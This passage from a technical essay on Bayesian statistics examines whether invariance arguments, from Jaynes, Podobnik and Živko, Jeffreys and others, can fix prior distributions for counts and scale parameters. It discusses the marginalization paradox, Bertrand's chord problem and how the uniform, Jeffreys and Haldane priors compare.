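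If the probability of each datum varies continuously with the parameter, no discrete family has a group of shifts fine enough to leave hardly any freedom in the prior. Suppose there were symmetries that shift the parameter by arbitrarily small amounts. Take a datum and an interval of parameter values on which its probability exceeds some number $\varepsilon$. Infinitely many tiny shifts carry this datum to labels that have probability above $\varepsilon$ at the middle of the interval. But fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ labels can have such a probability, so two different shifts must carry the datum to the same label. Carrying out one shift and undoing the other then leaves the datum in place and moves the parameter by a tiny step, so the probability of the datum must repeat after this step. Since the step can be as small as we like and the probability is continuous, the probability is constant.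 If this holds for every datum, the data carry no information about the parameter.

A digital clock loses even the discrete symmetry. Suppose it shows the number $n$ of completed ticks, each of length $\delta$, before a particle decays. Then

$$p(n\mid\tau)=\left(1-e^{-\delta/\tau}\right)e^{-n\delta/\tau}.$$

The log-likelihood ratio is again linear in $n$, so by the same argument as for the Poisson distribution, no relabelling of the ticks preserves the family. Read strictly, the desiderata fix the factor as $1/\tau$ for an ideal clock but do not fix it for a digital clock, however fine its ticks.

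A sudden break of this kind would be hard to accept, but Podobnik and Živko can avoid it. Under their version of desideratum II, microscopic changes in what a person knows must not cause macroscopic changes in plausibility. If the ticks last a thousandth of a picosecond, a reading of 5.000 picoseconds gives the physicist almost the same information as an ideal clock would, so the posterior should be almost the same. Something similar holds for the position. With $q=0$, every millimetre has the same total weight, and only the distribution within it is free. If the noise is many millimetres wide, the choice of $w$ hardly affects the probability of an interval as wide as the noise.

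This reply can't be used for one draw from an urn, because one draw is not close to any measurement with a continuous symmetry. The free region is half the range of $\theta$, whatever the number of draws.

### Two states of knowledge after one draw

A single draw also weakens the case for using a factor at all. As Podobnik and Živko concede, one draw allows only two states of knowledge, white and red, which they call "atoms", while the proof of Cox's theorem needs a continuous range.

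Terenin and Draper explain that the size of the domain matters to the proof because the solutions of a functional equation can depend heavily on the numbers for which it holds. For example, Cauchy's equation, $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$, has very different solutions on the rational numbers and on the real numbers.

One reply, in *The Inference Framework* (2022), is that the scale of belief can be continuous even if a discrete set of statements occupies only a few points on it. This is correct but not enough by itself, because Halpern's counterexample also uses a continuous scale. Its rule for "and" fails to be associative at values that never occur together in the problem, so the proof needs a reason for the rule to be associative at those values too.

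Embedding the draw in a larger problem provides one. Suppose that a person sees the ball only through a light meter in a dim room, and that the readings for white and red balls overlap. Let $r$ be the probability density of the observed reading for a white ball, divided by the sum of the densities for a white and a red ball. The likelihood is then proportional to

$$r\,\theta+(1-r)(1-\theta).$$

A clear view of a white ball corresponds to $r=1$, a clear view of a red one to $r=0$, and a completely ambiguous reading to $r=\tfrac12$. With a constant factor, for example, the probability that most of the balls are white is $(1+2r)/4$, which takes every value between 1/4 and 3/4 as the reading varies. The possible states of knowledge now form a continuous range, with the two atoms as its end points. Someone who used Bayes' theorem for every dim reading but another rule for a clear view would have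 to change their conclusions abruptly as the light improved. Halpern was reluctant to introduce events that nobody had asked about, but seeing a ball in poor light is not a far-fetched extension of drawing one.

The light meter also gives a continuous datum, so the proof about whole numbers no longer applies, but the meter does not introduce a continuous symmetry. A continuous group that maps the range of $\theta$, from 0 to 1, onto itself cannot move the end points. It must therefore preserve the distributions of readings from an all-red urn and an all-white urn. Every other urn gives a mixture of these two distributions, so the group preserves that mixture too and leaves every $\theta$ unchanged. Embedding justifies the form of the inference, the likelihood times a factor, but does not help us choose that factor.

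### What the missing guarantee means

Podobnik and Živko write that if a person chooses a factor for counts by some other criterion, "there is no guarantee that in this way our reasoning remains consistent". This could mean that the resulting probabilities may contradict one another, or that the desiderata do not uniquely determine them.

With a proper prior, the probabilities cannot contradict one another. The prior and the binomial formula define a joint distribution of $\theta$ and all future draws. Every posterior and every prediction is a ratio of two probabilities from this distribution, so the product and sum rules hold. The order of the draws makes no difference, and neither does relabelling $\theta$, provided one converts the density correctly. An improper prior can fail to give a posterior. With the factor $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, for example, there is no posterior until balls of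 both colours have been drawn.

Podobnik and Živko give an example of a result they consider logically unacceptable. Someone draws many balls from each of a number of urns, and every ball is red. Let $\lambda$ be the expected number of white balls in the draws from one urn, and suppose that white balls are rare enough for the Poisson formula to hold. A uniform prior for $\lambda$ gives the posterior density $e^{-\lambda}$, so the probability that $\lambda$ is above 3 is 0.05. With 100 urns, the probability that at least one has a $\lambda$ above 3 is 0.994. With more urns it approaches 1, so a person who has seen only red balls becomes certain that there are white ones. They add that other priors lead to the same kind of conclusion.

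This is odd but not contradictory. The calculation treats the urns as unrelated, so the person learns nothing about the next urn from a hundred red results in others. Anyone who thinks the urns were filled similarly should use a joint prior that connects them. For example, if all the urns have the same $\lambda$, the probability that $\lambda$ is above 3 drops to $e^{-300}$.

Moreover, the factor $1/\tau$ leads to the same kind of result for continuous measurements. Suppose that physicists observe one particle of each of 5,000 unrelated kinds, and that each particle decays after 1 picosecond. For each kind, the probability that the mean lifetime is above 1,000 picoseconds is 0.001. The probability that this is true of at least one kind is 0.993. If the urns show that inference from counts is flawed, the particles show the same about the inference that Podobnik and Živko consider guaranteed.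 (Their other objection, that intervals computed from such priors can miss the true fraction too often, concerns long-run frequencies.)

For counts, the desiderata don't determine which factor to use. Suppose two people know only that the draws are binomial. One uses a constant factor and the other uses $6\theta(1-\theta)$, and both see a white ball. The first gives the next ball a probability of 2/3 of being white, and the second gives it 3/5. Since they have the same information, IIIc requires their probabilities to be equal, but no desideratum determines which of them should change. In the lifetime problem, two physicists could resolve such a disagreement by comparing clocks and by matching joint and conditional inferences.

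The two people could agree on a rule. Podobnik and Živko mention a view in the literature that people should choose such priors by public agreement, much as they choose units of length and weight. If everyone used a constant factor for the white fraction, equal knowledge would always lead to equal probabilities, which is what IIIc literally requires. But agreeing on any other symmetric prior would also achieve this, so the choice would be a convention and would not follow from the desiderata.

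Podobnik and Živko would rather not assign numbers in such cases. They accept that $2n_0$ draws from an urn, all red, are stronger evidence against white balls than $n_0$ draws, all red, but they doubt that anyone can say how much stronger. For any two specific compositions, though, we can calculate this from the likelihoods. Ten red draws favour an urn without white balls over one with 10% white balls by 2.9 to 1, and twenty favour it by 8.2 to 1. This comparison doesn't require a factor, which is necessary only for a probability that takes all the possible compositions into account.

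### Groups that do not relabel the data

The proofs in this section concern groups that rename the data. Two proposals for counts each use a continuous group that acts on something other than the data.

Harney uses the square roots of the probabilities. For one draw from the urn these are $\sqrt{1-\theta}$ and $\sqrt\theta$. Their squares add up to 1, so they are the coordinates of a point on a circle, at an angle $\varphi$ with $\theta=\sin^2\varphi$. Rotations of the circle form a continuous group, and the only weighting that they all preserve is uniform in the angle. Expressed in terms of the white fraction, it is

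$$\pi(\theta)\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}},$$

the symmetric beta prior with $c=\tfrac12$. For the Poisson distribution, Harney's method gives a prior that is uniform in $\sqrt\lambda$.

Heller and Wang borrow their method from quantum physics and represent the urn by a point on a sphere instead of a circle. The white fraction $\theta$ increases evenly with the distance from one pole, measured along the axis. The longitude has no effect on the probability of any count. Rotations preserve area, and the area of a band around the axis is proportional to its height, so equal areas correspond to equal ranges of $\theta$ and the resulting prior is uniform. After one white ball, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the next ball is white, compared with 3/4 for Harney's prior. The two answers differ because the sphere adds the longitude, which no sequence of draws could reveal.

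The proofs do not cover these rotations because the rotations do not define a relabelling of $\theta$. On Harney's circle, the angles 45° and 135° both represent an urn that is half white, but a rotation by 10° takes the first to a white fraction of 0.67 and the second to 0.33. A rotation therefore does not connect two people who describe the same draws in different words, so IIIc does not support either prior. Both proposals need the further principle that a weighting that represents ignorance should be invariant under the chosen group.

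Another argument from the desiderata alone might still fix the factor for counts. Podobnik and Živko conjecture that their functional equation is the only one available, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such argument exists.

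## Jaynes's own route: making ignorance itself invariant

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes did derive priors for counts, one for the chance of success in repeated trials and another for the rate of random events. He used the same method as for continuous measurements, applying invariance to the prior itself before considering any data. Podobnik and Živko include this principle of group invariance among the *ad hoc* shortcuts that in general lead to inconsistent inferences.

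### Ignorance defined by a group

Jaynes thought that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior. The phrase becomes definite once a person lists the changes that would leave the problem looking exactly the same to them. If a change of unit made the lifetime problem look different to a physicist, the physicist must already have known something about the absolute scale. Ignorance of a scale is therefore a state of knowledge that no change of unit alters. Jaynes regarded the group of changes as a complete description of what the person knows if it has as many free numbers as the problem has parameters.

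For the two clocks this means that both physicists use the same function $\pi$ and that their priors give the same weight to the same range of lifetimes:

$$\pi(\tau)=a\,\pi(a\tau).$$

Setting $\tau=1$ gives $\pi(a)=\pi(1)/a$, so the prior is proportional to $1/\tau$. Podobnik and Živko's equation for the factor also contains a free multiplier $k(a)$, so they needed a further argument about an unknown width to reach the same result. Jaynes needs only one step because he fixes $k$ at 1.

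The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had already proposed $1/\tau$ for any parameter known to be positive. Jaynes showed that $1/\tau$ is justified because $\tau$ is a scale, and that being positive is not enough. For example, a location parameter $\mu$, whose invariant prior is constant, can be relabeled by a positive number $s$ with $\mu=s-1/s$. As $s$ runs from zero to infinity, $\mu$ covers the whole line, and the constant prior for $\mu$ becomes $1+1/s^2$ for $s$, rather than $1/s$.

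Jaynes did not think the infinite area of these priors was a sign of error. He admitted that exact invariance is an idealization, since nobody is so ignorant that a shift from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula would make no difference to a problem on Earth. He treated the invariant function as a background weighting that a person then combines with whatever else they know. For a lifetime known only to lie between 3 and 8 picoseconds, this gives $1/\tau$ cut off at those limits, the recipe that Podobnik and Živko reject.

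### A rate and a change of time unit

Suppose that events happen independently at an unknown rate, such as clicks of a detector near a weak radioactive source. Let $\lambda$ now stand for the expected number of events per unit of time, so that the probability of $n$ events in a time $t$ is

$$p(n\mid\lambda,t)=\frac{(\lambda t)^n e^{-\lambda t}}{n!}.$$

Jaynes imagined two observers whose watches run at different speeds. If one unit of the second observer's time equals $a$ units of the first's, then $t'=t/a$ and $\lambda'=a\lambda$, and the expected number $\lambda t$ is the same for both. Neither knows the time scale of the process, so both should use the same prior function, which again requires $\pi(\lambda)=a\,\pi(a\lambda)$. The prior for the rate is therefore $1/\lambda$.

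This is consistent with the proof that a continuous group cannot relabel whole numbers, because the count stays fixed and only the number expressing the observation time changes in the data. An observer who counts for 60 seconds and one who counts for 1 minute put different numbers into the formula, so their problems match only if we consider all observation times together. If the factor could depend on $t$, the comparison would hardly restrict it. For example, $e^{-\lambda t}$ would be allowed, because $\lambda t$ has no unit.

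Desideratum IIIa closes this gap by requiring the factor for a rate to be the same however long the physicist counts. Suppose a physicist counts for one minute and then for another. They can start from the factor for a one-minute count and update on each count in turn, or start from the factor for a two-minute count and update on the total. The likelihood is proportional to $\lambda^{n_1+n_2}e^{-2\lambda}$ either way, so the two routes agree only if the factors agree. The same holds for any other pair of durations, so comparing watches does constrain the factor. The desiderata do not provide this constraint for a count over a single fixed time.

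However, it is less than Jaynes wanted. If the two observers' priors may differ by a constant multiple, the condition becomes $k(a)\,\pi(\lambda)=a\,\pi(a\lambda)$, and every power $\lambda^{-r}$ satisfies it. A change in the time scale therefore preserves the form of any power prior, although Jaynes wrote that it would change the form of every prior except $1/\lambda$. For example, a constant prior for the rate per second is also a constant prior for the rate per minute, and the factor of 60 between them cancels from every posterior.

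The choice of power matters when there are few events. After three events in one minute, the probability that the rate is above five per minute is 0.27 for $r=0$, 0.12 for $r=1$ and 0.04 for $r=2$.

If the prior were a density with area one, the constant would have to be 1, because a change of label leaves the total unchanged. But every power of $\lambda$ has infinite area, so Jaynes's condition adds a separate judgment. It gives equal weight to the ranges from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 to 8 events per minute. A constant prior also has the same form in every unit, but it gives each of these ranges twice the weight of the one before. Jaynes described his principle as indifference between problems, in contrast to Laplace's indifference between events. Equal weights for these ranges, however, are a case of indifference between events. That judgment may be attractive, but it does not follow from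 giving the same answer to the same problem.

### Evidence that teaches a confused population nothing

The chance of success $\theta$ has no unit to change. Jaynes instead imagined a large population whose members disagree about $\theta$ because they read conflicting newspapers and each believes what their own newspaper printed. The function $\pi(\theta)$ describes how many people hold each opinion.

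Everyone now receives the same piece of evidence $E$, which is $a$ times as probable if the trial will succeed as if it will fail. By Bayes' theorem each person multiplies their odds of success by $a$:

$$\frac{\theta'}{1-\theta'}=a\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta'=\frac{a\theta}{1-\theta+a\theta}.$$

With $a=2$, someone at 1/2 moves to 2/3, and someone at 2/3 moves to 4/5. Jaynes defined total confusion as the condition in which every range of opinions contains as many people after these changes as before.

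A population with evenly spread opinions does not meet this condition. Before the evidence, half of its members think success less probable than failure. Afterward only those who began below 1/3 still do, so the fraction drops to a third. To find a population that does meet it, use the logarithm of the odds, $\omega=\ln[\theta/(1-\theta)]$. The evidence adds $\ln a$ to everyone's $\omega$, so the population stays the same only if the opinions are evenly spread in $\omega$. Converting back to $\theta$ gives

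$$\pi(\theta)=\frac{d\omega}{d\theta}=\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

The weight between 1/2 and 2/3 is $\ln 2$, and so is the weight between 2/3 and 4/5, as the condition requires.

The constant multiplier causes no trouble here. Leaving it free would also allow a factor $e^{-q\omega}$ in the prior, but exchanging the names "success" and "failure" turns $\omega$ into $-\omega$ and forces $q=0$. The difficulty is with the group itself, because only the exchange of colours relabels the draws. Multiplying the odds does not produce a second observer with the same problem, so IIIc does not apply.

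The meaning of $\theta$ is also ambiguous. Jaynes noticed that the prior had become a "probability of a probability", and he introduced the population to avoid this. He then let its members "coalesce again into a single mind", that of a statistician who uses $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$ together with the binomial formula. In that formula $\theta$ is a fixed property of the urn. Someone who is certain that $\theta=1/2$ keeps a probability of 1/2 for the next draw after any number of white balls. But members of the population change their $\theta$ when the evidence $E$ arrives, so $E$ cannot consist of draws. A draw changes the statistician's weights, from $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$ to $1/(1-\theta)$ after one white ball, but does not move anyone from one value of $\theta$ to another.

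The group also has a more physical interpretation. Suppose white balls are rougher than red ones, so that a hand in the urn is $a$ times as likely to pick up any given white ball as any given red one. If the white fraction is $\theta$, the chance of drawing white is $a\theta/(1-\theta+a\theta)$, which is Jaynes's transformation. Requiring the same prior function for the fraction and the chance, whatever the roughness, gives his prior when $k=1$. But IIIc does not impose this requirement, because the probability of the draws, written in terms of the fraction, has a different formula from the binomial, so the two problems are not the same.

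Jaynes had another reason for liking this prior. A chemist who sees one sample of an unknown compound dissolve in water expects the rest to dissolve too, but the uniform prior gives the next sample a probability of only 2/3. Jaynes did not claim that his group was the only possible one, and he left open whether other definitions of ignorance might be as good or better. Harney defines ignorance using rotations of a circle, and Heller and Wang use rotations of a sphere. These definitions lead to different priors for the same urn.

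### Left- and right-invariant priors

The choice of group matters for continuous measurements too, once there are two parameters. A reading can be written as $x=\mu+\sigma\xi$, where $\mu$ is the true position, $\sigma$ is the width and $\xi$ is noise of a standard shape. At least three groups arguably express ignorance of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Each stretches small areas in the plane of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by some factor, and with $k=1$ the prior has to compensate.

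| Change | $\mu$ becomes | $\sigma$ becomes | Areas grow by | Prior with $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ruler | $a\mu+b$ | $a\sigma$ | $a^2$ | $1/\sigma^2$ |
| Jaynes's change | $\mu+b$ | $a\sigma$ | $a$ | $1/\sigma$ |
| New standard noise | $\mu+c\sigma$ | $d\sigma$ | $d$ | $1/\sigma$ |

A new ruler changes the reading after the noise has entered, while a new standard changes what people mean by the position and width of the noise. For example, one person might take $\mu$ to be the median of the readings and another the lower quartile, which lies a fixed number of widths below it. Mathematicians call the first change multiplication from the left and the second multiplication from the right, so $1/\sigma^2$ is the left-invariant prior and $1/\sigma$ the right-invariant one. For shifts alone, or changes of unit alone, the order of two operations makes no difference and the two priors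 coincide. They differ when stretching and shifting are combined, because the order then matters. For example, doubling 1 and then adding 3 gives 5, while adding 3 and then doubling gives 8.

Jaynes reached $1/\sigma$ with a transformation that keeps the shift and the stretch separate. The position moves by $b$, the width grows by $a$, and the distance of a reading from the true position also grows by $a$:

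$$x'-\mu'=a\,(x-\mu).$$

Applying this transformation to actual readings requires knowing $\mu$. With $a=2$ and $b=0$, a reading of 12 becomes 14 if the true position is 10, but 16 if it is 8. So the transformation does not connect the problems of two observers who record the same event in different units.

Jaynes's prior gives the better answer here. With normal noise, it gives a probability of one half that the true position lies between two readings, whereas the left-invariant prior gives 0.71. Symmetric noise makes each reading equally likely to fall on either side of the true position, so two readings lie on opposite sides of it half the time.

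The result also depends on how many operations a person includes. Jaynes noted that with only his change of scale and not the shift, the prior is $1/\sigma$ times an arbitrary function of $\mu$.

### The marginalization paradox

In 1972, the statisticians Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid published two examples in which priors like these give two different answers to the same question. They published a long study with James Zidek in 1973 that followed up on these examples. The example that bears on $1/\sigma$ concerns the ratio $\zeta=\mu/\sigma$, such as a signal's strength relative to its noise.

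Suppose that there are $n\ge2$ readings with normal noise, and define

$$R=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum x_i^2},\qquad z=\frac{\sum x_i}{R}.$$

A change of unit alters $R$ but not $z$. In terms of these summaries, the likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\zeta^2}{2}-\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{zR\zeta}{\sigma}\right).$$

Alice uses all the readings and the joint prior $\sigma^{-m}$, where $m=1$ is Jaynes's choice and $m=2$ is the left-invariant one. Replacing $\mu$ by $\zeta$ multiplies her density by $\sigma$. She then integrates over $\sigma$, substituting $u=R/\sigma$, and finds

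$$f(\zeta\mid\text{readings})\;\propto\;e^{-n\zeta^2/2}\,H_{n+m-3}(z\zeta),\qquad H_j(w)=\int_0^\infty u^{\,j}\,e^{-u^2/2+wu}\,du.$$

$R$ has dropped out, so her answer depends on the readings only through $z$. Bob sees this and decides to start from $z$ alone. The distribution of $z$ depends only on $\zeta$, and the likelihood is proportional to $e^{-n\zeta^2/2}H_{n-1}(z\zeta)$. Bob multiplies this likelihood by his own prior $\pi(\zeta)$.

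If Alice uses $1/\sigma^2$, her function is $H_{n-1}$ as well, and Bob agrees with her by taking $\pi(\zeta)$ constant. If she uses $1/\sigma$, her function is $H_{n-2}$, and Podobnik and Živko prove that no prior of Bob's can reproduce her answer. A short version of the proof goes as follows. Agreement for all $z$ and $\zeta$ would require

$$\frac{H_{n-2}(z\zeta)}{H_{n-1}(z\zeta)}=h(z)\,\pi(\zeta)$$

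for some function $h$. At $\zeta=0$ the left side is the same for every $z$, so $h$ is constant. At $z=0$ it is the same for every $\zeta$, so $\pi$ is constant too. The ratio on the left would then have to be constant, but it falls toward zero as $z\zeta$ grows.

For readings of 1 and 3, Alice's probability that $\mu$ is positive is 0.85 with the prior $1/\sigma$ and 0.95 with $1/\sigma^2$. Bob also gets 0.95 if his prior is constant.

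The paradox therefore arises for the prior recommended by Jaynes and by Podobnik and Živko, but not for the left-invariant one. Stone and Dawid blamed improper priors, but $1/\sigma^2$ also has infinite area, so infinite area alone does not cause the conflict. The conflict depends on the prior's form in terms of $\zeta$ and $\sigma$. In those variables, $1/\sigma^2$ becomes $1/\sigma$, the usual prior for a scale, while $1/\sigma$ becomes a constant.

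The conflict cannot occur with a proper prior. If Alice's answer is the same for every $R$, then averaging it over $R$ for fixed $z$ changes nothing, and the average is what Bob should believe. With an improper prior, the total weight over $R$ may be infinite, and then there is no distribution to average over. *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors* (2003) traces all the difficulties to the step where Alice drops $R$ after finding that her answer does not depend on it. Dawid, Stone and Zidek had justified the step by intuition and later stated it as a formal "reduction principle".

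### Jaynes's reply and the rejoinder

Jaynes replied in 1980 that Alice and Bob reason from different information. Alice knows that the readings come from a distribution with unknown position and width, while Bob reasons as if only $z$ and $\zeta$ existed. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, a chapter of his textbook, Jaynes later blamed errors of logic and intuition that supported one another. His general remedy for paradoxes of infinity was to start with a proper prior, finish the calculation, and only then take the limit as the prior spreads out. He accepted any limit of proper priors for which Alice's posterior converges to a proper density.

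Dawid, Stone and Zidek answered a draft of this chapter in 1996 and restated their case in a later comment on a paper by Joseph Chang and David Pollard. In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology*, they regret the word "paradox" and prefer "inconsistency", because a paradox disappears on closer inspection and they think this conflict does not.

Their example can be translated into particle decays. Someone times the decay of one particle of each of two kinds on a clock of unknown speed. The decay times are $x$ and $y$, and the mean lifetimes are $1/(\theta\phi)$ and $1/\phi$. Only the ratio of lifetimes $\theta$ is of interest, and it has a proper prior $\pi(\theta)$. Alice gives $\phi$ a constant prior. With $z$ now meaning $y/x$, her posterior is proportional to $\pi(\theta)\,\theta/(\theta+z)^3$. Bob uses only $z$, and his posterior is proportional to $\pi(\theta)\,\theta/(\theta+z)^2$.

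Jaynes's remedy would seem to support Alice. Give $\phi$ the proper prior $\varepsilon e^{-\varepsilon\phi}$, which becomes flatter as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Her posterior is then

$$\frac{\pi(\theta)\,\theta}{[\varepsilon+x(\theta+z)]^3}$$

up to a constant, and for fixed data it tends to her original answer. Stone and colleagues object to keeping the data fixed. Under the proper prior $\phi$ is typically about $1/\varepsilon$, so the decay time $x$ is typically about as small as $\varepsilon$. The distribution of $x/\varepsilon$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$ at all. However flat the prior becomes, $\varepsilon$ does not become negligible beside the decay times that the prior itself leads one to expect. With a proper prior close to $1/\phi$, by contrast, $x$ does become large compared with $\varepsilon$, and the posterior tends to Bob's.

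They also offered to bet against anyone who uses Alice's posterior. Suppose a coin toss sets $\theta$ to 1 or 10, and $z$ turns out to be 1. Alice's formula gives $\theta=1$ a probability of 0.94, and Bob's gives 0.75. In a long series of trials, with $\phi$ chosen independently of $\theta$, $\theta$ is 1 in 75% of the cases where $z$ is close to 1, so Alice would lose money at her own odds.

This seems decisive against the constant prior for $\phi$, but neither Jaynes nor Podobnik and Živko would use that prior. Because $\phi$ sets a scale, both use the prior $1/\phi$, which gives Alice and Bob the same answer. Podobnik and Živko note that the first of the 1972 examples gives no paradox once one uses the appropriate factor. The ratio $\mu/\sigma$ is a harder case.

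### Podobnik and Živko's answer

For the ratio, Podobnik and Živko agree with Alice. They argue that Bob violates desideratum IIIb by throwing away information when he reduces the readings to $z$. His sampling distribution has a different form from hers, so he starts from different knowledge and should not expect the same answer. In Podobnik and Živko's simulations, intervals computed from Alice's posterior with the prior $1/\sigma$ contained the true ratio exactly as often as she stated.

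The charge of lost information is hard to defend if it refers to the value of $R$. Alice would give the same answer for any other $R$ with the same $z$, so by her own account $R$ is irrelevant to the ratio. The reply makes more sense as a claim about the model, since in their theory the factor depends on the form of the sampling distribution. But that claim raises the problem of the two voltage meters again.

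Suppose two amplifiers with unknown gains record the same signal with noise of the same strength. Their outputs have different positions and widths but the same ratio $\zeta$. The first gives readings of 1 and 3, and the second gives $-1$ and 1. Someone who applies the factor $1/\sigma$ to the first pair, then updates on the $z$ of the second by Bayes' theorem, gets a posterior proportional to $e^{-2\zeta^2}H_0(z_1\zeta)H_1(z_2\zeta)$. Reversing the order of the amplifiers swaps $H_0$ and $H_1$. The odds of $\zeta=2$ against $\zeta=0$ are 3.2 times as large in one order as in the other, which violates IIIa. With the factor $1/\sigma^2$, the order makes no difference.

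Podobnik and Živko arrived at $1/\sigma$ by matching joint and conditional inferences, and the same conflict arises when their argument is applied to the ratio $\zeta$. An observer who starts with the joint factor $1/\sigma$ and then learns $\zeta$ is left with a constant factor for $\sigma$. A colleague who always knew $\zeta$ faces a pure scale problem and uses $1/\sigma$. The two agree only if the joint factor is $1/\sigma^2$, whereas matching on the position or the width requires $1/\sigma$.

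The clash is clearest when the true position is zero, because $\mu=0$ and $\mu/\sigma=0$ are the same fact. After readings of 1 and 3, an observer who learns this fact as a statement about $\mu$ gives $\sigma>5$ a probability of 0.18, while one who learns it as a statement about the ratio gives 0.47. *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* explains this kind of discrepancy, which mathematicians call the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. An exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so conditioning on it makes sense only as a limit. We can approach $\mu=0$ through strips in which $|\mu|$ is below some small number, or through wedges in which $|\mu|$ is below a small multiple of $\sigma$. The wedges are wider where $\sigma$ is larger, so they give more weight to large values of $\sigma$.

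Podobnik and Živko could defend $1/\sigma$ for ordinary measurements by saying that an instrument's maker normally reports a width or a position to within some tolerance, which corresponds to the strips. But this defense depends on how people usually learn such facts, which the desiderata do not cover.

### Bertrand's chords

A much older puzzle also depends on the choice of group. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are uniformly distributed around the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc.

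Jaynes argued that the question has a definite answer because it does not specify exactly where the circle is. The answer must therefore stay the same if the circle moves slightly relative to the random lines. Only a uniform distribution of distances from the centre has this property, and it gives 1/2. In 1973 he published a full solution and reported that an experiment had confirmed it.

His argument assumes that the lines exist independently of the circle, like straws thrown onto a floor from far away. Suppose instead that someone chooses the two end points with a spinner mounted at the centre of the circle. The spinner moves with the circle, and the circle's size doesn't affect the probability, so the answer is 1/3 for every position and size. This procedure fits a question that leaves position and size unspecified just as well as straw-throwing does. The two answers differ because the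 circle moves while the lines stay put in the first case, and everything moves together in the second. Bertrand's question does not specify which of these changes should leave the problem the same, and an experiment with straws can confirm the answer only for lines produced that way.

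## The priors in use for counts and how much they disagree

People who analyze counts have to report results even when no symmetry argument gives them a prior, and in practice most choose one by some formal rule. Kass and Wasserman (1996) reviewed these rules in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* and noted that hardly anyone still defended a particular prior as the logical expression of ignorance. Most statisticians had come to treat such priors as conventions, an idea that goes back to Jeffreys, but they have never agreed on which one to adopt.

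### Four rules and three priors

The uniform prior $\pi(\theta)=1$ for the fraction $\theta$ of white balls in an urn comes from Laplace's equal weights for equal ranges, or from Bayes's assumption that every number of white draws is equally probable. It adds to the desiderata the judgment that probability should be spread evenly over $\theta$ rather than over $\theta^2$ or some other parameterization. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) offers the more modern reason that the uniform distribution has the largest entropy of all densities between 0 and 1. But entropy also changes with the parameterization unless it is measured relative to a base density, and Kass and Wasserman remark that choosing the base density is almost as hard as choosing the prior.

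In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same beliefs under every label. It uses the Fisher information, which is the average curvature of the log-likelihood. For $n$ white balls in $n_0$ draws,

$$I(\theta)=-E\!\left[\frac{\partial^2\ln p(n\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta^2}\right]=\frac{E[n]}{\theta^2}+\frac{n_0-E[n]}{(1-\theta)^2}=\frac{n_0}{\theta(1-\theta)},$$

because the average number of white balls is $n_0\theta$. Jeffreys took the square root as the prior, which for the urn is the one that Harney obtained from rotations of a circle:

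$$\pi(\theta)\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}.$$

For another label $\varphi$, the information is $I(\theta)\,(d\theta/d\varphi)^2$, so its square root changes by the factor $|d\theta/d\varphi|$, as a density should. Two people who take their priors proportional to this square root therefore start with the same beliefs, even if one describes the urn by $\theta$ and the other by $\theta^2$. Under the uniform rule, their beliefs would differ.

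The added assumption is that ranges deserve equal weight if draws can distinguish the values inside them equally well. A few draws distinguish nearby fractions better near 0 and 1 than in the middle, so the range from 0 to 0.1 gets a probability of 0.20 and the equally wide range from 0.45 to 0.55 gets 0.06. This seems an odd belief for an ignorant person, since it depends on what draws can reveal and not on how anyone filled the urn. Jeffreys did not always follow the rule. He had earlier recommended a constant prior for a parameter confined to a bounded interval, and he used one for an unknown chance when he tested hypotheses.

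José Bernardo reached the same formula in 1979 from another direction, and James Berger later developed the method with him. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, measure what an experiment can be expected to teach by the average of $\ln[f(\theta\mid x)/\pi(\theta)]$ over parameter and data. The natural step would be to pick the prior that makes this average as large as possible. For one draw from the urn, though, that prior puts probability 1/2 on an all-white urn and 1/2 on an all-red one, because a single ball then settles everything. Bernardo's remedy was to imagine the experiment repeated without end. As the number of repetitions grows, the only part of the average that still depends on the prior is

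$$\int\pi(\theta)\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

which is largest when $\pi$ is proportional to $\sqrt{I}$. For the urn, this "reference prior" is therefore the same as Jeffreys's. It rests on the assumption that an ignorant person should be ready to learn as much as possible from infinitely many draws, even if they will only ever make ten.

The last of the common choices bears the name of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane:

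$$\pi(\theta)=\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

Jaynes derived the Haldane prior from his population of confused newspaper readers. Kass and Wasserman describe a 1965 rule in which Novick and Hall looked for a beta prior that is improper but yields a proper posterior after the smallest sample that could reasonably be required, here one ball of each colour. The desiderata include neither the invariance of the population nor the idea of a smallest sample.

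All three priors are symmetric beta priors, with $c=1$ for the uniform, $c=\tfrac12$ for Jeffreys's and $c=0$ for Haldane's. The posterior mean is

$$\frac{n+c}{n_0+2c},$$

as if the person had seen $c$ balls of each colour before starting.

### One white ball in ten draws, or none

The table compares the priors after ten draws. An upper bound of 0.364 means there is a 95% posterior probability that the white fraction is below 0.364.

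| Prior | Mean, 1 white in 10 | 95% upper bound, 1 in 10 | Mean, 0 in 10 | 95% upper bound, 0 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.167 | 0.364 | 0.083 | 0.238 |
| Jeffreys, reference | 0.136 | 0.331 | 0.045 | 0.171 |
| Haldane | 0.100 | 0.283 | none | none |

The differences shrink with more data. For 5 successes in 30 trials, Berger and colleagues give a posterior mean of 0.188 under the uniform prior and 0.177 under the Jeffreys prior. They consider this difference negligible because the posterior standard deviation is about 0.07.

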